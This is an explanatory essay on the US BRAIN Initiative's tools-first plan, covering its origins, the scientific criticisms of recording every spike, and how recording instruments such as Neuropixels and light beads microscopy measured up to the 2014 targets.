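# The BRAIN Initiative's tools-first plan and what it delivered

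## How the BRAIN Initiative began

The BRAIN Initiative is a United States research programme that funds the development and use of new instruments for studying the brain. President Barack Obama announced it on 2 April 2013. The name stands for Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, runs the largest part of it. Its planners chose a tools-first approach, in which the money would go mainly to instruments and methods for some years, and then mainly to using them to answer scientific questions. The idea dates from about eighteen months before the announcement and was originally narrower than the programme NIH developed.

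### The Brain Activity Map

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on, mostly through spikes. In a spike, the voltage across the cell's membrane jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. The cell then releases chemicals onto its neighbours at junctions called synapses. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord spikes, for instance, the muscle fibres it touches twitch. A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out a function. The knee-jerk reflex uses one of the smallest circuits. A tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, which makes sensory neurons with endings in that muscle spike. These neurons drive the motor neurons that make the muscle contract.

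Seeing a face or recalling a street involves far more neurons than the one or few that physiologists had traditionally recorded at a time. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, thought that this habit was holding the field back. In September 2011, at a meeting of neuroscientists and nanoscientists in an English country house, he proposed building tools to record "every spike from every neuron" in a circuit. In *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, Yuste (2017) recalls borrowing Francis Crick's comparison of studying single neurons to watching a television screen one pixel at a time. Several people in the room objected that the plan was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce more data than they could handle. George Church, one of the pioneers of the Human Genome Project, replied that critics had made the same objections to that project, which had then finished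 early. His reply addresses feasibility and cost, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about data, because geneticists already knew how a stretch of DNA encodes a protein, while nobody had an equivalent rule for interpreting spikes.

Yuste, Church and three others drafted a white paper that same evening and soon sent it to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2012) then made the scientific case in *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics*, published in the journal *Neuron* that June. They called for a large public project to reconstruct the full record of activity across complete circuits. They argued that a circuit's function is "an emergent property" that arises from the coordinated activity of many neurons, so it can't be found by studying any single one.

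For example, two neurons might each spike in half of all moments. Under a red light they always spike together, and under a green light one spikes exactly when the other is silent. An experimenter who records one neuron at a time finds each active half the time under both lights, so neither appears to respond to colour. But recording both at once reveals the colour from a single moment. The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons, because *n* neurons have only *n* average firing rates but 2ⁿ possible patterns of spiking and silence at any instant. Ten neurons have 1,024 such patterns and thirty have more than a billion.

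The number of possible patterns does not show that a brain uses them, and Yuste's reasons for thinking it does were partly theoretical. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield had described model networks in which neurons feed back on one another and settle into stable group patterns, called attractors, that can serve as memories. Yuste suspects that such groups are the real units of the neural code, and reports evidence from his own laboratory that they exist in mouse cortex. He also acknowledges that the ideas may be "just plain wrong". The Brain Activity Map therefore rested on a hypothesis that the instruments of the day could not test properly, and this was much of the argument for building better ones. Yuste and Church (2014) made the same point for general readers in *The New Century of the Brain*, writing that the perception of a flower may be visible only in the combined activity of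 hundreds or thousands of neurons, and that the tools to record that activity did not exist.

According to Harvard Magazine, the proposers suggested starting with the medulla of the fruit-fly brain, which has 15,000 neurons, and working up to a piece of mammalian brain with several million. In *Science* in March 2013, Alivisatos (2013) and ten co-authors wrote that researchers should be able to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years, at least ten times as many by year ten, and a million by year fifteen, enough for the whole brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex. They wanted single-cell and millisecond resolution. They called the project "essentially a technology-building research program" with three goals: to record the neurons of a circuit, to control them individually, and to understand what the circuit does. Control was necessary because observing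 a circuit cannot establish what any part of it causes.

### The announcement and the first year's money

Talks with the White House science office lasted a year and a half. During that time the group held workshops with more than a hundred experts, and the genome project remained the model. Alivisatos and his co-authors cited an estimate that $3.8 billion spent on the genome had produced $800 billion of economic activity. Obama made a similar argument in his February 2013 State of the Union address, putting the return at $140 for every dollar.

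At the launch in April 2013, President Obama asked for tools that would show how individual cells and circuits interact "at the speed of thought". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) also described the prospect of new ways to treat, cure and prevent disorders such as Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. It put the federal contribution for fiscal year 2014 at approximately $100 million: $50 million from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), $40 million from NIH and $20 million from the National Science Foundation. These three figures add up to $110 million, and they also appear in *Administration's BRAIN Initiative* (2013), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics. NIH made $46 million of new awards in that first year, slightly more than planned, and later budgets were much larger.

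Four private partners joined the Initiative. The Allen Institute for Brain Science expected to spend more than $60 million a year on related projects, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute at least $30 million a year, and the Kavli Foundation about $4 million a year for ten years. The Salk Institute promised over $28 million in all. Much of this money was for work already under way. The Allen Institute had started its ten-year project on the neural code in March 2012, and Howard Hughes had opened its Janelia Farm campus in 2006, partly to work on imaging technology. Kavli's figure included income it expected from the endowments of existing institutes. The private sums therefore reflect the amount of tool-building going on around the Initiative more than the amount the Initiative prompted.

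### From mapping activity to understanding circuits

A working group of fifteen outside scientists, led by Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford, did the detailed planning. NIH's charge to the group included patterns of activity, as the Brain Activity Map had, but as a way to learn how circuits function and how the brain produces "complex thoughts and behaviors". The group's final report, NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), defined the task as understanding the circuits and activity that give rise to mental experience and behaviour. Understanding any one circuit, it said, requires knowing its cell types, the connections between them, their electrical and chemical activity over time, and what that activity does, so a complete record of spikes would supply only part of what was needed.

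Both plans refer to circuits, but the BRAIN Initiative added structural mapping to the earlier proposal's focus on recording activity. In *Neural Circuit Mapping Project*, an early version of that proposal, Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues (2012) hoped to record every spike and then infer the wiring from the spikes. Most of the neuroscientists who discussed anatomy at a workshop in May 2013 wanted the wiring mapped directly. The workshop's report, *Physical and Mathematical Principles of Brain Structure and Function Workshop* (Bilimoria, 2013), describes the Initiative as "an expanded version of BAM" (the Brain Activity Map), on the grounds that measurements of activity mean little without maps of structure and behaviour to compare them with. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later approved nine priorities for the first year's money. BioCentury's *NIH sets priorities for BRAIN Initiative*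 lists among them a census of cell types, a structural map of the brain, and large-scale recording, which means measuring many individual neurons at once.

Cell types are classes of brain cells that researchers group by gene activity, shape, connections or electrical behaviour. In the retina, for example, ganglion cells send spikes down the optic nerve to the brain. Bipolar cells, which come one step earlier in the pathway, pass on their signals without spiking, so a researcher who recorded only spikes would miss them.

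A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in a brain or a piece of one. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, few enough that biologists were able to trace its wiring by hand from electron-microscope images in the 1980s. People use the word loosely, so it is important to specify the scale of the map. *The BRAIN Initiative* (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes maps made by magnetic resonance imaging from maps made by electron microscope. The first resolve about two millimetres at best and show only the large tracts of a living human brain, while the second show single synapses. Other methods work at scales between these two, tracing the projections of individual cells across a brain without resolving every synapse.

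Yuste writes with some regret that the proposers had no part in carrying out their own idea, and adds that this removed any conflict of interest. That is true of the six people who signed the 2012 paper in *Neuron*, but not quite true of the wider group of proposers. Karl Deisseroth, John Donoghue and Terrence Sejnowski signed the 2013 article in *Science* and then sat on the NIH working group that wrote *BRAIN 2025*, which set seven goals with dated milestones. Some of the members who recommended investing in tools were themselves toolmakers. Deisseroth was a leading developer of optogenetics, and Roger Tsien had developed the calcium indicators on which Yuste built his career. This doesn't make their judgement wrong, and it would have been odd to plan new instruments without people who knew how to make them.

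### What could be measured in 2013

The oldest of the instruments is the electrode, a fine conducting probe that an experimenter lowers into the brain to detect the voltage changes of nearby neurons. An electrode in a rat's hippocampus may record a burst of spikes each time the animal crosses a particular corner of its box. The neuron producing those spikes is called a "place cell". Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but they detect only nearby cells and have to push through tissue to reach them.

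Calcium imaging gives up some of that speed to record more neurons at once. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, and an indicator (a dye or an engineered protein) changes its fluorescence when it binds calcium, so a microscope can film the activity. Calcium levels fall much more slowly than a spike does, so several spikes in quick succession tend to blur into one flash. Yuste was using the method early, in December 1988, when as a graduate student he stained every neuron in a slice of developing rat cortex. His films soon showed the cells blinking. His colleague Larry Katz told him to change the microscope's old, flickering lamp. Yuste instead added tetrodotoxin, which blocks the sodium channels that neurons need to spike, and the blinking stopped, indicating that it came from spikes.

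Voltage imaging uses indicators that respond directly to membrane voltage. In principle, it can show one neuron inhibiting another. The second cell's voltage dips slightly and no spike follows, which calcium imaging would usually miss.

Perturbation means switching chosen neurons on or off to test what they cause. The main method in 2013 was optogenetics, in which researchers use genetic techniques to put light-sensitive channels or pumps into selected neurons, then turn the cells on or off with light. Suppose certain neurons always spike just before a mouse turns left. If making them spike with light makes the mouse turn left, they can cause the turn; if nothing happens, the spikes may only accompany it. Jorgenson and colleagues note that tissue scatters light, so reaching deep structures usually requires an optical fibre, and that the technique could select a type of cell much more readily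 than a single cell in a behaving animal.

NIH's working group said researchers could record hundreds of neurons at once, up from one a short time before. Participants at the May 2013 workshop said hundreds and "possibly even thousands". Researchers had recorded thousands in the retina, but that was an isolated case and the neurons were all ganglion cells. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a human about 85 billion, according to C&EN (2013), the magazine of the American Chemical Society. A thousand neurons would therefore be about one in 75,000 of a mouse's.

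Misha Ahrens and Philipp Keller filmed 80 per cent of the roughly 100,000 neurons in the head of a young zebrafish, where earlier work had managed 2 or 3 per cent, as C&EN's *Mapping The Brain Onto The Mind* (2013) reported. They published on 18 March, eleven days after the article in *Science* had set a target for 2018 of recording tens of thousands of neurons with millisecond timing. They had already met the target for the number of neurons but not for timing, because their microscope captured one cross-section of the brain every 30 milliseconds, far too slow to time individual spikes. Young zebrafish are also transparent, unlike mice, which makes their neurons easier to film.

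### Three questions about the results

We can judge whether researchers built the tools that the planners asked for by comparing dated targets with published performance. The zebrafish film shows why this comparison is fair only when both refer to the same animal, depth in the brain, speed and number of cells.

Whether the Initiative caused those tools to exist is harder to establish. In June 2013, before NIH had made any BRAIN awards, the Society for Neuroscience's *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (2013) listed calcium imaging, voltage imaging, light-sheet microscopes and optogenetics as recent breakthroughs. Grant records and acknowledgements in papers can show who funded later improvements to these tools, and citation records can show who cited them, but none of these records can show what the same laboratories would have built with other money. That would require a comparison with similar work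 outside the programme, or at least a detailed history of a particular instrument.

Even if the answer to both is yes, we may not know whether the tools led to explanations of how circuits work. The most direct test is to apply the methods to a system people already understand and see whether they recover the right answer. Nobody has the answer in advance for a real brain, so the nearest substitute is an account of a circuit that correctly predicts what will happen when an experimenter perturbs it. Reviews by the Initiative's own advisers are relevant to all these questions because the advisers know the field in detail, but many of them also work in it and have an interest in its funding. The objections that neuroscientists raised at the outset cannot settle how the programme turned out, but they do provide criteria for success and failure.

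## Arguments that the tools would outrun the questions

NIH's working group proposed a ten-year programme starting in fiscal 2016, with the first five years mainly for building tools and the next five mainly for discovery. That order makes sense if a lack of instruments is holding the field back, but several neuroscientists thought a shortage of ideas held it back at least as much. Hardly any of them opposed new instruments, and one, Eve Marder, helped write the plan. They disagreed with the planners, and sometimes with each other, about how much scientists must already know before a recording of ten thousand neurons is useful.

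### Whether every spike is worth recording

Partha Mitra, a theoretical biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal* that the project's goal was incoherent even if engineers could build the technology. The article had appeared by 8 March 2013, when a linguistics blog discussed it in *How to Study Brains*. Mitra was therefore criticising the proposal to record every spike, some weeks before Obama announced a programme and more than a year before NIH's plan for it.

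He pointed out that spikes depend partly on the network and partly on what is happening outside the animal. Nobody could interpret a complete record of spikes without an equally complete record of stimuli and behaviour. And because no two animals have the same history, the measuring would never end. An experimenter could avoid this problem by recording fewer neurons in a controlled setting, but neuroscientists were already doing that.

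Mitra also thought spike recordings were the wrong kind of data to collect. They describe what one brain did on one occasion, but scientists want to know what a brain would do under any circumstances. Linguists similarly distinguish the sentences a person happens to say from the knowledge that lets them say new ones. Mitra wanted to map the brain's wiring and the physiology of its individual cells, because these determine which activity is possible and could in principle be used to calculate every spike.

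The working group's plan addressed much of this criticism by setting separate goals for cell types, wiring, stimulation and theory alongside the one for recording. Mitra himself said, in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Weigh In on Obama's BRAIN Initiative*, that researchers did need tools to record from many neurons, and asked for equal emphasis on anatomy and physiology. Stimulation also partly answers his point that recordings describe only what one brain did on one occasion, because when an experimenter makes neurons spike in a pattern that the animal never produced by itself, the response is evidence about what the circuit would do in new circumstances.

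One of Mitra's claims can be tested directly. He wrote that laboratories had been recording dozens to hundreds of neurons together for two decades without learning anything dramatic, and that correlations between pairs of neurons accounted for much of what they saw. If that is true in general, recording thousands at once may add little. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, a manageable number compared with their 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of spiking and silence.

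A model fitted to pairs of neurons may not work in general. Suppose two neurons spike independently at random, each in half of all moments, and a third spikes whenever exactly one of them does. Any two of the three look unrelated, and only someone recording all three at once could find the rule. If circuits contain many dependencies like this, the model will wrongly predict how often larger patterns occur, and the errors should be obvious in large recordings. If the model keeps working for thousands of neurons, Mitra was right. Researchers need large recordings to find out, which is an argument for building at least some of the tools.

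Florian Engert, a neuroscientist at Harvard, argued in *The Big Data Problem* (2014) that the volume of data, which Yuste's first critics had feared, was the wrong thing to worry about. He estimated that imaging one mouse brain with an electron microscope would produce 500 petabytes, or 500 million gigabytes. But someone studying the circuit wants only the list of connections. With 100 million neurons and about 1,000 connections each, the list has 10¹¹ entries and takes up a few hundred gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Filming the activity of the whole brain 1,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds would also produce 500 petabytes. If each neuron spiked five times a second, the film would contain 500 billion spikes, which Engert estimated would take up 500 gigabytes.

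Software, some of which did not yet exist, would reduce the data, but a scientist would still have to know what to look for in the result. Engert thought the hard part was "formulating precisely the question of what we actually want to know", ideally before collecting any data. He doubted that new technology would fundamentally change neuroscience, but he considered it a good use of money. He agreed with the Initiative's aims because he thought the useful product of whole-brain imaging was the technique itself, which each laboratory could adapt to its own experiment.

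Sejnowski, Churchland and Movshon (2014) were more hopeful about collecting data first. They expected that a deeper understanding would eventually emerge as data sets grew, as it had in other sciences. Sejnowski was on the working group, which took a similar view when it compared future users of recording tools to Galileo with his telescope. That comparison supports Engert's position about as well as the planners'. Galileo did find moons around Jupiter that nobody had asked about, but his observations of Venus mattered because Copernicus's theory, by then nearly seventy years old, predicted a full set of phases and Ptolemy's did not.

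The claim that understanding will eventually emerge from larger data sets is also hard to test, because no failure so far can count against it. A fairer test would be whether other researchers, with their own questions, later found explanations in data that one laboratory had collected for general use, and whether those explanations survived a perturbation experiment. If that happens often, the planners were right to collect first, but Engert's view looks better if nearly all the good explanations come from experiments designed around a question.

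### Circuits that differ but behave alike

Even a well-designed experiment can leave the mechanism uncertain, because several different circuits may produce the same activity. Marder, of Brandeis University, encountered this problem in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that drives the movements of a crab's or lobster's stomach. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen recorded from inside three kinds of lobster neuron, called AB, PD and LP, and then realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits fitted the recordings.

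The trouble came from electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to another. They join AB to PD, so inhibiting one also affects the other. Eisen and Marder used light to inactivate neurons one or two at a time and found that LP was acting on PD. The effect then reached AB through the electrical synapses, which had made it seem that LP inhibited AB directly.

The right wiring diagram still leaves the strengths of the connections unknown. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a computer model of the circuit behind the lobster's pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order: AB and PD together, then LP, then a group called PY. The model had one cell for each group and seven synapses. Four of the synapses could take five different strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and the three synapses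 onto PY could take six. There were also five versions of the AB/PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, each with different electrical properties. The number of possible circuits was therefore

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

and the researchers simulated every one of them. They then applied stricter and stricter requirements.

| Requirement | Circuits left | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
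| The three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Fifteen features of the rhythm also fall within two standard deviations of the average in 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All fifteen features also come within 10% of those of one chosen medium-speed circuit | 633 | 0.003% |

If the chosen circuit belonged to a real lobster, a researcher who had measured its rhythm to within 10 per cent on all fifteen features would still have 633 candidate circuits. Across those candidates, most of the synapses range in strength from absent to the model's maximum. Testing more than five or six strengths per synapse would have produced more candidates.

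Researchers could infer some features of the circuit from its rhythm. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the 452,516 circuits that passed the lobster test, and it is weak in real lobsters too. The speed of the rhythm depended largely on which version of the AB/PD cell the circuit contained. Activity can therefore identify the features that a circuit's function depends on most, while leaving others undetermined. A later modelling study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, altered 100 versions of a similar circuit that had all behaved alike. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties.

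Prinz and colleagues call their model semi-realistic. It leaves out two cell types, and they note that real circuits also have to work when neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond) act on them, a requirement that might rule out more candidates. But earlier experiments had found severalfold differences between animals in the membrane currents of the same identified neuron, so real circuits probably vary in this way. If so, there may be no single correct set of strengths to find.

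This is awkward for Mitra as well as Yuste. Every circuit in the table has the same wiring diagram, apart from those with a synapse set to zero. Mitra also wanted to measure the cells' physiology, but he would have needed to do so in the same animal as the connections, because values from another lobster might belong to a different solution.

Perturbation helped Eisen and Marder choose among nine diagrams, so a programme that invests in perturbation tools has a partial answer. But perturbation doesn't always work. Marder describes a model of only five neurons in which three different mechanisms produced almost identical changes in the circuit's output. Large brains contain many more parallel pathways, and she expected these to make perturbations hard to interpret for years to come.

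Marder was on the working group, so the planners had access to this argument, and they discussed how neuromodulators can in effect rewire a circuit. This does not show that they had solved the problem. In her essay, published eleven months after their report, Marder wrote that the new connectome projects would only allow researchers to form hypotheses about how circuits might work. She also considered wiring diagrams absolutely necessary and expected major breakthroughs from the new technologies. She seems to have thought that the tools were worth building and that much of the difficult work would come afterwards.

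Marder's objection can be tested experimentally, and it may hold for some circuits but not others. Researchers could fit several models to recordings from one animal, use each to predict the effect of a perturbation that nobody has tried, and count how many predict it correctly. Detailed measurement has identified the mechanism if the successful models all work in the same way, but the objection holds for that circuit if models with different mechanisms keep predicting correctly.

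She also worried about how people would analyse the data. When she and her colleagues first stained the crustacean stomach's nervous system for serotonin, they could see the essential finding in the first image. But a finding about thousands of neurons usually appears only after heavy statistical processing, often with software whose assumptions its users don't fully understand. Researchers can test such methods on a system they already understand, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did with a microprocessor.

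### Whether behaviour should come first

Researchers may also learn little from accurate measurements of a circuit if they don't know what the circuit is for. In 2017 Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that scientists should usually analyse a behaviour in detail before studying the neurons that produce it.

Krakauer and colleagues relied on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. An optogenetic experiment may show that certain neurons are necessary for a movement and that activating them is enough to produce it. Researchers then tend to write that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the movement, but Krakauer and colleagues think this only restates the result. Such a description can fall far short of the rules an engineer would need to make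 a robot do the same thing.

The barn owl is one of their best examples. It can locate a sound in the dark. A noise from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and in 1948 Jeffress proposed a procedure for turning this delay into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along lines of different lengths to a row of detectors, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, it triggers the detector whose line from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its line from the right. That detector's position in the row gives the direction. Over the following decades, experimenters who knew what to look for largely confirmed this scheme in the owl's brain.

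Gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure and a different circuit. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as further evidence that researchers need a theory of the task, but it also supports the case for recording neurons. Researchers identified the problem by analysing behaviour, but they had to look inside the brain to learn how each animal solved it.

Weakly electric fish are a more worrying case. They sense nearby objects through distortions in an electric field that they generate. Experimenters used to study this sense by distorting the field across the entire fish. Detailed tracking of hunting fish later showed that prey distort only a small patch of the field, and that the fish interpret the wide distortions as communication from other fish. When experimenters switched to small distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handled the two kinds of signal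 differently. Recording more neurons with the old stimulus would probably not have revealed this system.

Krakauer and colleagues also replied to Yuste that, by his own reasoning about emergent properties, behaviour has properties that no group of neurons has, so it deserves study in its own right. They compared it to a flock of birds, whose rules nobody could discover by dissecting one bird. In Scientific American's *Is Neuroscience Limited by Tools or Ideas?*, Mitra supported the call to study natural behaviour but rejected this part of the argument. He wrote that simple rules for each bird do reproduce the patterns of a flock in a computer, so everything about the flock can be explained in terms of birds. Both claims can be true, because the rules may be enough to predict the flock even if dissecting a bird cannot reveal them.

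NIH's working group had called behaviour an "indispensable anchor" for neuroscience three years earlier and gave it a chapter in its report. But none of the seven goals concerned behaviour in itself, and much of the chapter is about tools, such as virtual reality for animals and software that sorts video of them into behaviours. Krakauer and colleagues agreed that behaviour was important but were sceptical of automated methods like these, because they thought that collecting behavioural data blindly, in bulk, would not show what a behaviour does for the animal.

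NIH did add a programme for measuring behaviour together with brain activity, Brain Behavior Quantification and Synchronization (BBQS), but only in fiscal 2023, nine years after the Initiative's first awards. Miller, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAIN Initiative: A Pioneering Program on the Precipice*, name it among the projects that the early investment in tools "helped launch". Krakauer and colleagues recommended the reverse order, with behaviour studied first. The programme also started too late to show how the first decade might have gone with more attention to behaviour.

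Krakauer and colleagues picked their cases to support their argument. The cases show that starting with behaviour can work, but not how often starting with neurons works. A better test would be to take all the circuits that researchers can now explain well and check whether the study of behaviour or of neurons came first in each. A clear counterexample would be a recording that revealed an ability nobody had suspected. Place cells come close, and the working group named them as the sort of discovery it hoped for. But the psychologist Edward Tolman had already argued in 1948 from rats' behaviour in mazes that they form something like a map.

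### Money and people

Some neuroscientists complained, more practically, that a large programme would draw money and people away from small laboratories with questions of their own. Scientific American's *Harvard's Whitesides Gives Brilliant Critique of Mammoth U.S. Brain Project* mentioned such complaints in 2013. Europe's Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a human brain, provoked a much bigger protest. In July 2014, nearly 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter questioning its science, and a mediation committee later called for an overhaul of its scientific goals, according to the magazine Nautilus.

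The American programme drew no protest on that scale, perhaps because NIH divided the money among many separate grants. By 2024 the programme had made 1,575 awards to 1,705 lead researchers at 265 institutions, according to Miller and colleagues. The money was widely spread, but small laboratories outside the programme may still have lost out. Engert had suggested splitting the work by type. Contract firms could produce wiring maps in bulk, as they already did with DNA sequences, because a wiring map is a well-defined product. Individual laboratories would keep whole-brain imaging for their own experiments.

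The working group said that the Initiative should "supplement, not replace" other neuroscience. Part of its budget came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that authorised money specifically for it, so NIH could not simply have given that money to other laboratories. The rest came through the ordinary appropriations of ten NIH institutes and centres, where it more plausibly competed with other research. Comparing the number and size of NIH grants to individual neuroscience laboratories before and after 2014 with those in fields that had no such programme would help test whether the Initiative displaced other work. The critics' case would be stronger if the trend were worse in neuroscience, and weaker otherwise.

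A tool programme can also change what people study without reducing their funding. Mitra complained in his later essay that researchers now study vision in mice, which do not especially depend on it, because mice are the animals with elaborate genetic tools. Miller and colleagues agree that genetic tools had narrowed neuroscience to a handful of species. But they say this happened in the decades before the Initiative, which they credit with promoting work on other animals, including voles, bats and cephalopods. Counting the species used in published circuit studies each year would help show who is right.

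Building the tools first also carried the risk that funding would fall just as researchers were due to use them, as it did in 2024. The Cures Act money fell on schedule, Congress did not make up the difference, and the Initiative lost $278 million, or about 40 per cent of its funding. The working group had planned for these years to be spent using the tools to make discoveries. NIH stopped accepting new applications for the Targeted BRAIN Circuits Projects, which had supported research on how circuits work. Miller and colleagues, who work in the field and wanted Congress to restore the money, warned that progress in understanding brain function could suffer if nobody combined the new cell atlases and wiring maps with such research. Marder had written something similar about connectomes nine years earlier.

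## Recording and stimulation tools compared with the 2014 targets

NIH's working group set targets for each half of its ten-year plan, due in September 2020 and September 2025. *BRAIN @ 10* (Ngai, 2024), an official account of the first decade, lists many successes but few measurements. John Ngai wrote it as the programme's director, so he had an obvious interest in a favourable verdict. The table therefore relies on technical papers where they give figures.

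| Target | Due | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon probes with hundreds to thousands of contacts spread in three dimensions, able to record and stimulate | 2020 | Neuropixels (2017): 960 contacts, 384 in use at once, 30,000 samples a second, recording only | Mostly met, and on general sale |
| Widely usable instruments for 10,000 to 100,000 neurons in behaving mammals | 2020 | About 12,000 neurons before 2021; 207,030 in 2021, at 4.7 samples a second | Number met, wide use uncertain |
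| Instruments for 1 to 10 million neurons in a behaving mammal | 2025 | Light beads microscopy (2021): 1,065,289 neurons at 2.2 samples a second, down to about 0.6 mm | Lower end met in one laboratory |
| Voltage sensors that reliably detect spikes in living animals | 2020 | Spikes from many neurons at once in young zebrafish | Met in a transparent animal by 2026 |
| Millisecond imaging of volumes deep in opaque brains | 2025 | Close, but not routine, in mid-2026 | Probably late |
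| Separate control of 100 neurons, then ten times more each year | From 2021 | New light-sensitive proteins; Ngai gives no count of neurons | Open |
| Human functional MRI at about 0.1 cubic millimetre | 2020 or 2025 | Ngai gives no resolution | Open |
| "Brain button", a self-contained human implant | 2025 | Early trials of speech prostheses and adaptive stimulators | Related devices only |

A neuron count is hard to interpret without a sampling rate. The light beads microscopy record covers about 1,400 times as many neurons as two Neuropixels probes recorded in one mouse, but each contact on those probes takes about 13,600 times as many samples a second. The probes can show which of two neurons spiked first when the spikes are five milliseconds apart. The microscope can't, because it samples each neuron only once every 455 milliseconds.

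### Neuropixels

Wiring used to limit how many neurons an electrode could record. Every contact needed its own connection out of the brain, so more contacts meant a thicker probe or a heavier cable. In 2013 the probes available to most laboratories had at most 64 contacts, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. *From Neurons to Cognition* describes the standard silicon design as one to eight shanks (the needles that enter the brain) with up to 64 contacts on each. By 2015 one specialist group had recorded more than 300 neurons with 16 shanks and 1,024 contacts, but its amplifiers were too bulky to use on a freely moving animal.

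In *Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity*, Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017) used a computer-chip manufacturing process to fit 960 contacts on the shank of the Neuropixels probe, which is 10 millimetres long, 70 micrometres wide and 20 micrometres thick. Circuits built into the probe's base amplify, filter and digitize the signals, then send them out along one thin cable. The experimenter chooses 384 contacts to record from at a time, enough to cover about 4 millimetres of the shank. Each chosen contact is sampled 30,000 times a second, which gives about 30 samples for a one-millisecond spike.

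A typical contact picks up about seven neurons, and a typical neuron appears on nine or ten contacts. Software uses this overlap to tell the neurons apart. A spike that is strongest on one contact and fades over its neighbours probably comes from a different cell than a spike that peaks five contacts further along. The neuron counts therefore come from sorting software, whose output people check by hand, and Jun and colleagues call the cells "putative" neurons. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018), co-written by two of the probe's main developers, lists data processing and working out exactly where in the brain each contact had been as remaining difficulties.

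One probe in an awake mouse with its head held still recorded 206 neurons in the cortex, hippocampus and thalamus, and two probes together recorded 741 neurons in five structures. Jun and colleagues found no significant loss of spiking over eight weeks across 14 implants in the prefrontal cortex of rats, and a probe in one mouse was still working after 150 days.

This probe meets most of the 2014 target, with hundreds of contacts and all the built-in electronics that the working group specified. But its contacts lie along a single needle, so they do not sample a three-dimensional block of tissue, and the 2017 version cannot stimulate. *Multiregion neuronal activity* describes a later model, Neuropixels 2.0, with four shanks that can record from an area 750 micrometres wide and 720 deep. Two of these probes fit on one mount, which brings the recording closer to three dimensions. *Large-scale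 high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a version for monkeys that has 4,416 contacts on a 45-millimetre shank.

All of these models record from 384 contacts at once, so later designs added recording sites but not simultaneous channels per probe. Engineers could have provided more channels. *Time Multiplexed Active Neural Probe with 1356 Parallel Recording Sites*, also from 2017, presents a probe that records from all of its contacts at once. But its shank has about three and a half times the cross-section of a Neuropixels shank, and a larger shank damages more tissue.

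Neuropixels has the best evidence of wide use of any tool in the table. The consortium's laboratories had more than 400 prototypes in 2017, according to the Simons Foundation's *‘Neuropixels’ Expand Access to the Brain* (2017), and the developers planned to sell probes for €1,000 each from July 2018. Sales opened that autumn at €1,200. HHMI reported that 600 probes were ready and that at least 2,400 more would follow in 2019. The first 600 were for 30 orders of 20 probes, and the minimum order after that was five, so those 3,000 probes could have filled at most 510 orders. This is a limit on planned orders, not a count of laboratories, but production on that scale goes far beyond a demonstration by the inventors. Matt Jones, whose laboratory at the University of Bristol tested the prototypes, said his team went from recording a few dozen neurons at a time to routinely recording more than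 600.

### Filming a million neurons

Two-photon microscopy is the standard way to film neurons inside opaque tissue. It uses a pulsed infrared laser, and the indicator in the neurons fluoresces only where two photons arrive almost together, which in practice happens only at the laser's focus. The microscope builds an image by moving this focus from point to point. To film at several depths, it normally has to scan each one in turn.

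*High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution* (Demas, Manley and colleagues, 2021) introduced light beads microscopy, which films 30 depths in one scan. A set of mirrors splits each laser pulse into 30 copies that enter the brain 6.7 nanoseconds apart and focus at depths about 16 micrometres apart. The indicator's glow fades in about 7 nanoseconds, so the time at which light reaches the detector shows which depth it came from. The 30 copies take 201 nanoseconds, nearly all the time between laser pulses.

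The deeper copies need more power, because tissue scatters light. Over each 16 micrometres the useful light falls by a factor of e^(−16/200), or about 8 per cent, since 200 micrometres is the average distance that this light travels in brain tissue before it scatters. Demas and colleagues compensated by sending the strongest copies deepest. On each trip around the mirrors, a fraction *T* of the light leaves for the brain and the rest goes round again, so each copy has (1 − *T*) times the power of the copy that left before it. The two losses balance if

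1 − *T* = e^(−16/200), which gives *T* ≈ 0.077

and the researchers adjusted their mirror to let through about 8 per cent.

The researchers also saved time by measuring only every 5 micrometres across the tissue. This spacing is fine enough to find a neuron's cell body, which is 10 to 20 micrometres wide, but not to see its branches. The area they could film depended on how often they wanted to measure each neuron.
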